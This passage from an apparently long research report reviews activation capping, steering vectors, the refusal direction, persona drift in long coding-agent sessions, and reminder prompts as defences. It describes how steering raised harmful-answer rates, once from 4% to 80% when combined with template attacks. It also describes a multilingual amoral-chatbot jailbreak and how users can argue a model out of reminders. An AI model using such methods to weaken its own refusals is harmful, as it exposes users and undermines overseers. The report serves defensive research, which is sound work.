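EQ-Bench tests whether a model recognizes emotions in a dialogue. A model can recognize them perfectly and still give a cold answer to someone in distress. In the replayed conversations, capped models responded supportively, but Lu and colleagues did not ask distressed people whether the replies helped.

Pushing a model toward the Assistant may have different effects on different models because their default Assistants differ. The traits most similar to Llama's default include "supportive" and "generous", while Gemma's include "methodical" and "structuralist". The push might therefore make Llama kinder and Gemma more clinical.

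Lu and colleagues suggest that language models could compare steered and unsteered answers in pairs. Human readers would be better judges of fiction and emotional support. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference for the uncapped answers would take about 780 independent comparisons, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance, which a company could easily afford.

### How steering can weaken refusals

Constant steering can also make a model less safe in ways unrelated to the trait it targets. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models toward or away from traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple attacks that wrap a request in a fixed template.

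Steering raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. The changes were usually below 15 points without an attack. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the rate was 4% without steering and 80% with both an attack and steering toward self-awareness.

Li and colleagues explain this with a "refusal direction", which they found by subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction makes the model more likely to refuse. A steering vector that points partly along it has the same effect, and one that points partly against it makes refusal less likely, whatever trait the vector represents. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly toward refusal, which made the models harder to attack but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

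Under one of the attacks, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. The relationship was steepest in Qwen 2.5 32B, where a cosine similarity of −0.1 instead of 0 would predict about 19 more harmful answers per 100 for each unit of steering strength.

The explanation works less well than these percentages suggest. Judging by the reported statistics, they come from only about nine vectors per model. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average change in harmful answers fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. It should have fallen much more if that part caused nearly all of the problem. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers restore what was removed.

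Herbster and colleagues cite further evidence that steering can have broad effects. In one study, a single direction could induce or remove emergent misalignment. In a safety benchmark, steering one trait often changed others.

### Can developers remove this safety cost?

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), later developed a better repair. They trained a program to find the harmful part of each steering vector instead of assuming that it lay along the refusal direction. The program searched for one direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests without losing the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests.

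They tested three models, steering them toward corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers over seven scenarios, one without an attack and six with different attacks. The program was trained on only three of the six attacks.

| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
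| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector repaired by the new method | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept an average of about 88% of their intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly more than 100% in the other two. They did not meaningfully increase refusals of everyday requests. On 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, they raised refusals by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

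Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety can be separated from the useful effect. That seems right for these vectors, provided the program includes both constraints. When they dropped the constraints in a test on Llama, the rate of false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended behavior largely disappeared. For their main tests, they also chose the three behaviors that were easiest to steer, and a vector with a weaker or messier effect might be harder to repair.

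### Which side effects would apply to capping?

The large increases in harmful answers came from adding vectors at full strength to every token. A cap makes no change above its threshold, so it cannot weaken a refusal there. Below the threshold, it pushes activations toward the Assistant, which probably strengthens refusal. When Lu and colleagues steered toward the Assistant, refusals rose slightly in some models.

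The more plausible safety problem with capping is therefore that the model refuses too much. The four benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal this, because few of their questions sound dangerous. A developer could test for it with harmless requests that use alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. With little extra work, the developer could also measure the similarity between the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction at each capped layer, to see whether the cap pushes activations the wrong way along the refusal direction at any of them.

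A ceiling on a narrower trait, such as the ethnic hatred in Grok's case, is riskier. If the vector for that trait resembles the one for opposing LGBTQ rights, subtracting it could make the model less likely to refuse other harmful requests. The ceiling would subtract it only in replies that scored high for hatred, but refusals matter most in those replies. The repair method might solve this, but its published tests cover added vectors, not ceilings.

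Subtracting a bad trait after fine-tuning carries the usual risks of constant steering. The sycophancy vector pointed against refusal in Li and colleagues' models, so subtracting it should usually strengthen refusals, though it might not in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Anthropic's experiments, Li and Kasneci found that steering in either direction made several attacks more successful.

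Preventative steering removes the vector before release, so the vector can't interfere with refusals directly. Training with it still has an effect, which Tang and colleagues found could be good or bad. A developer has to test the finished model, because the vector's similarity to the refusal direction describes the model during training, not the final weights.

### Computing and engineering

These defenses add little computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations contain 8,192 numbers, capping one token takes about 33,000 arithmetic operations per layer, or about half a million for 16 layers. Running the model takes roughly 140 billion operations per token, about 270,000 times as many.

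Herbster and colleagues measured the time for Llama on four H100 graphics processors, steering one layer and generating one answer at a time.

| Method | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 |
| Uniform | 60.62 |
| Target | 60.84 |
| Mirror | 61.29 |

The researchers attribute the differences to measurement noise, since uniform steering was faster than no steering at all. Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 gigabytes. If the mirror method's extra 0.41 milliseconds were real and every layer added the same amount, capping 16 layers would take 6.6 milliseconds more per token, a slowdown of about 11%. The true figure is probably much lower. The researchers make no claim about speed in commercial systems, which answer many users at once.

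Preparing a cap takes more work than running it. Lu and colleagues used 912,000 answers to set the threshold for each model, which comes to about 270 million tokens at 300 tokens per answer. Testing one combination of layers and threshold then takes 1,100 jailbreak prompts and 3,112 benchmark problems, so a search over 100 combinations would require more than 420,000 further answers. A large laboratory can easily do this, but it would be a substantial job for a small company.

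A simpler direction can take much less data to build. Herbster and colleagues used only 50 training scenarios for each trait, but they still had to search for the best layer in each model. That layer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so settings from one model are a poor guide to another.

A developer might be able to keep the same Assistant Axis through minor updates and recheck only the threshold and the benchmarks. The evidence comes from an honesty vector, which Herbster and colleagues took from the original Llama and used on a version they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and to 74.6% with the mirror method.

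## Do the results hold for current models, and do simpler measures compete?

Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without step-by-step reasoning. Companies now deploy models that reason before answering, use tools and can work on one task for hours. Both tested models are also dense, which means they use all their parameters for every token, while some current models use only a fraction of theirs. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the newer models tested in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token.

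No one appears to have published a test of capping on a model of this kind, on a reasoning model, or on a task that lasts for hours. The closest evidence is about whether newer models drift in long sessions and whether the Assistant Axis works outside English.

### Personal questions after hours of coding

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions donated by 29 people. Most came from software projects, and all used Claude Code or Codex CLI, which are coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The main session had 9,643 messages.

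To measure drift without disturbing a session, the researchers copied the session at a chosen point, asked the copy one unrelated question and then discarded it. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and layout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0, for stating personal preferences without hedging, to 3, for disclaiming them. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

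One question was about the model's favorite programming language. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had no personal preferences "in the way humans do". Midway through the session, it answered "Python" and praised the language's instant feedback.

The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organizations on the main session, all but one at 12 points. Scores on five coding questions fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Among the models tested at all 12 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B fell the most, by 0.83 each, while Cohere's Command R7B rose by 0.15. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted how much a model's score changed.

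Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models in the capping experiments, hardly changed. But a small gap can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 was stable only because it talked freely about its preferences in both cases, scoring 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session.

Later tests covered newer models, with ten sessions for each.

| Model | Developer | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.20 |
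| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0.01 |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are at opposite ends of this range, so a developer can't assume a new version will behave like the previous one.

The small values in the table may not mean anything. For Sonnet 5, the main judge's average gap was 0.165 over all 57 sessions, but the averages from judges in five model families ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed more on the order of the models. All five placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

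Calling the result drift is also a problem because, in the main session, every model read a transcript that Claude had produced, with Claude's turns presented as the model's own. Ding and colleagues did not test how each of the 23 models changes over a long session of its own.

### Why summarizing the session didn't help

When a session becomes too long for a model's context, a coding agent replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues compared drift before and after 169 compactions and did not find clear evidence that removing most of the old text restores the model's usual manner. Drift fell by 0.03 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.07 to an increase of 0.02.

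This is probably because the change doesn't build up over time. In the main session, Sonnet 4.5 differed from its filler control after one message, and Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th message. Over the whole collection, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions both had about the same effect as the intact history.

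The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the context. A summary of coding work is still about coding work, and new messages soon follow it. In the main session, the researchers took each "after" measurement 100 messages past the compaction, so the effect would have had plenty of time to return. Microsoft's turn limit was more drastic than compaction because it made users start a new, empty conversation.

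Lu and colleagues similarly found that a user's latest message largely determined where their models fell on the Assistant Axis. However, they also found that coding kept models close to the Assistant. The two results may be compatible because Lu and colleagues measured activations while the models discussed code, whereas Ding and colleagues told the models to set the coding aside and asked about their tastes.

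### A change of manner is not yet misconduct

No question in the coding study invited a model to do anything harmful. In six models that drifted, the gap averaged 0.63 for questions such as "Are we friends?" but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?". A model that named a favorite language usually still identified itself as an AI. Ding and colleagues warn against using their scores to call one model safer than another.

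The change did cause a practical problem. The researchers told models to output one terminal command with no introduction or formatting. Four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after a real session than after filler, and their answers were typically 1.5 to 10 times as long. That could break a program that expects only the command. The session made no difference when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 for one exact word or an exact piece of data.

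The Assistant Axis may have little to do with this behavior. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B part of a coding session, which lowered its projection on the axis, then steered the model back toward the Assistant at layer 32. As they increased the steering, the projection recovered but the behavior score fell by 0.24, meaning the answers became slightly less like those of the expected assistant.

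This could be because the Assistant end of the axis includes consultants and reviewers. A consultant asked for the best programming language will name one rather than say "I don't have preferences." The test used only four steering strengths, including zero, at a single layer, and the researchers did not check whether steering made the text less fluent. Capping acts at layers 46 to 53 and might have worked differently. Even so, a developer who sees a healthy projection can't assume that the model's answers have returned to normal.

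### When models talk to each other

Many current systems feed one model's output to another, so there may be no human to change the subject. To study such conversations, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began similarly across models but ended in a style typical of that model. This also happened when the researchers removed the assigned sides or repeated some debates with different random seeds. They call these endpoints attractors, by analogy with the states that a physical system settles into.

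They cite an extreme example from Anthropic. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanging symbols.

Pairing different models brought their final styles 23.6% closer on average, but the influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way from its own usual endpoint toward its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku already did.

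Haiku was the hardest model to move in these debates but among the easiest in the coding study, possibly because the main coding transcript came from another Claude model and drew Haiku toward the style of its own model family. Resistance to drift doesn't seem to be fixed for a given model, so a developer who wants to know how well a persona holds has to test it with the kinds of partners and text it will encounter in use.

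Ko and Geiping measured style and expressed opinions in the debates rather than harmful behavior. They also did not measure where the endpoints fall on the Assistant Axis, so it is unclear whether a cap would affect those endpoints.

### The axis in other languages

The capping experiments were in English, but commercial chatbots answer in many languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted a separate Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B for each of 31 languages, using translated roles and questions.

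The axes were related to the English axis but not identical to it, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate measurements of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. Measurement noise explains only part of the differences from English, since two separately measured Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886.

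Yoo and colleagues then tested steering against a jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot that never refuses. They combined it with 315 harmful requests in each of nine non-English languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help in 51.1% of cases. The strongest steering toward the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%, while steering away from the Assistant raised it to as much as 57.7%.

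The reduction is about 55%, similar to the figures for capping in English, although constant steering is a blunter method. At least one language was far from the average. In Chinese, the unsteered model never gave an answer the judge rated as fully harmful, so the average for the other eight languages was about 0.575.

Extracting the axis in the conversation's language helped only slightly. Harmful assistance was less frequent than with the English axis at every strength of steering toward the Assistant, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. For a developer who can't repeat the extraction in every language, the English axis is probably good enough.

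Yoo and colleagues did not test capping, but they compared the default Assistant's average activations in each language with the published capping threshold, a minimum set for English. Only English was above it. A cap with the English settings would therefore raise the activations of the average default answer in all 30 other languages, and by the most in those with the least text online. This might make the model harder to jailbreak in those languages, or it might harm good answers. The benchmarks that showed no loss under capping were in English, so they don't show whether answers in other languages would get worse.

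It is uncertain how strict the published threshold is, but the comparison also suggests that it is fairly strict. If the minimum were loose enough to leave much of the role-play unchanged, ordinary Spanish or German answers should score well above it, and they do not. However, switching languages may itself lower the projection.

These results come from one jailbreak, and the researchers relied on machine translation and automated judges without having native speakers check either. Differences between languages also matter for monitoring. Some of the first complaints about Grok in July 2025 came from Poland, and Polish is not among the 31 languages tested. An alarm calibrated only in English might have missed the change in Polish, or it might already have been raising false alarms for weeks.

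### Reminding the model who it is

A reminder is much easier to add than an activation cap. Ding and colleagues inserted a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the next question. The user first told the model that it was an AI assistant with no "aesthetic preferences" and no continuity between sessions, and the model acknowledged this. The user then asked for a bare terminal command, and the model supplied one.

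The researchers used ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 to compare this exchange with several alternatives. A score of 3 again means a fully assistant-like answer.

| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Scripted reminder and example | 2.91 |
| Same instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

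The reminder's effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still got the top score on all five questions 20 exchanges after the reminder, and Sonnet 5 was still close to the top score about 100 messages later. The reminder also worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt, at least in the four Anthropic models tested.

However, the reminder nearly states the answers to some of the questions. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can get full marks on "What kind of code do you find most beautiful?" by following instructions. The exchanges unrelated to the model's character also raised the score. Sonnet 5's success rate on four output formats that the reminder never mentioned rose from 82.1% to 90.2% with the reminder and to 89.4% with the exchange about unit conversions. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as making models more compliant in general, rather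 than as a specific cure for drift.

Leins and colleagues tested reminders on a harder task. They had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. A panel of the same four models rated the students' symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models drifted out of character.

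A general reminder to stay in character slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description of the character slowed it by 35% to 38%. The best method used a second model, which compared recent ratings with the early ones and wrote specific advice on what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, and the character faded in every other condition too.

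Sending reminders only after signs of drift appeared worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. An alarm goes off only after the character has changed, while a schedule may prompt a reminder sooner. Monitoring helped when it showed both what had gone wrong and when. This favors persona vectors over the Assistant Axis, because a reading for a named trait such as sycophancy could help someone write a specific correction, which a low projection on the axis could not do.

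The 87% figure needs some caution because the second model saw the same 18 ratings that determined the final score, so it may have coached the student to do well on the questionnaire. The direction of change also differs from the cases in this report. These models were losing an unusual assigned character and probably returning to their ordinary manner, whereas Sydney seems to have moved away from its ordinary manner in its conversation with Roose. Leins and colleagues left out the default persona because earlier work had found little drift in it.

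Neither team compared its reminders with activation capping. Ding and colleagues came closest. Their reminder restored the behavior score and steering did not, but they steered Qwen 3 32B and tested the reminder on other models. They also did not test whether a reminder reduces harmful answers to jailbreaks, as capping did in its main published result.

Reminders and activation caps probably have different weaknesses. Anyone who uses a model through a developer's interface can add a reminder, but because it is only text in the context, a user can argue against it or tell the model to ignore it in a jailbreak prompt. Users cannot alter a cap, but it apparently needs a suitable threshold for each language.

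An outside researcher could compare capping and reminders directly on Qwen 3 32B, using the 1,100 jailbreaks from the capping experiments under four conditions: no defense, a cap, a reminder, and both. With that many prompts, the test could detect a difference of about six percentage points between two conditions. It should also include long conversations with emotional users, because a reminder that still works after 100 messages about code may fail within ten messages from someone who wants the chatbot to love them.

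### What companies say they use

No developer appears to have reported using activation capping or preventative steering in a commercial product. Anthropic's posts on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis describe experiments on other companies' open models, not on Claude.

A company could monitor activations without steering or capping them, so a statement that it monitors them would not show that it uses these defenses. It might also be using probes that detect misuse, like the ones Schwarz studied, rather than monitoring the model's persona.

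It is hard to tell from a commercial model's behavior whether it uses a cap. Anthropic helped develop capping, yet its Opus 5 had the largest drift gap of the newer models in the coding study. Opus 5 could still have a cap, because steering along the axis did not restore these answers in Qwen, and a cap might not have changed them in Opus 5 either. GPT-6 Astra's tiny gap could come from a cap or equally from ordinary training.

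Probably no large developer uses capping in a public product, since a company that had made it work at scale would have good reason to say so. But companies don't disclose every safeguard, and they could test a cap on a small share of conversations without outsiders noticing.
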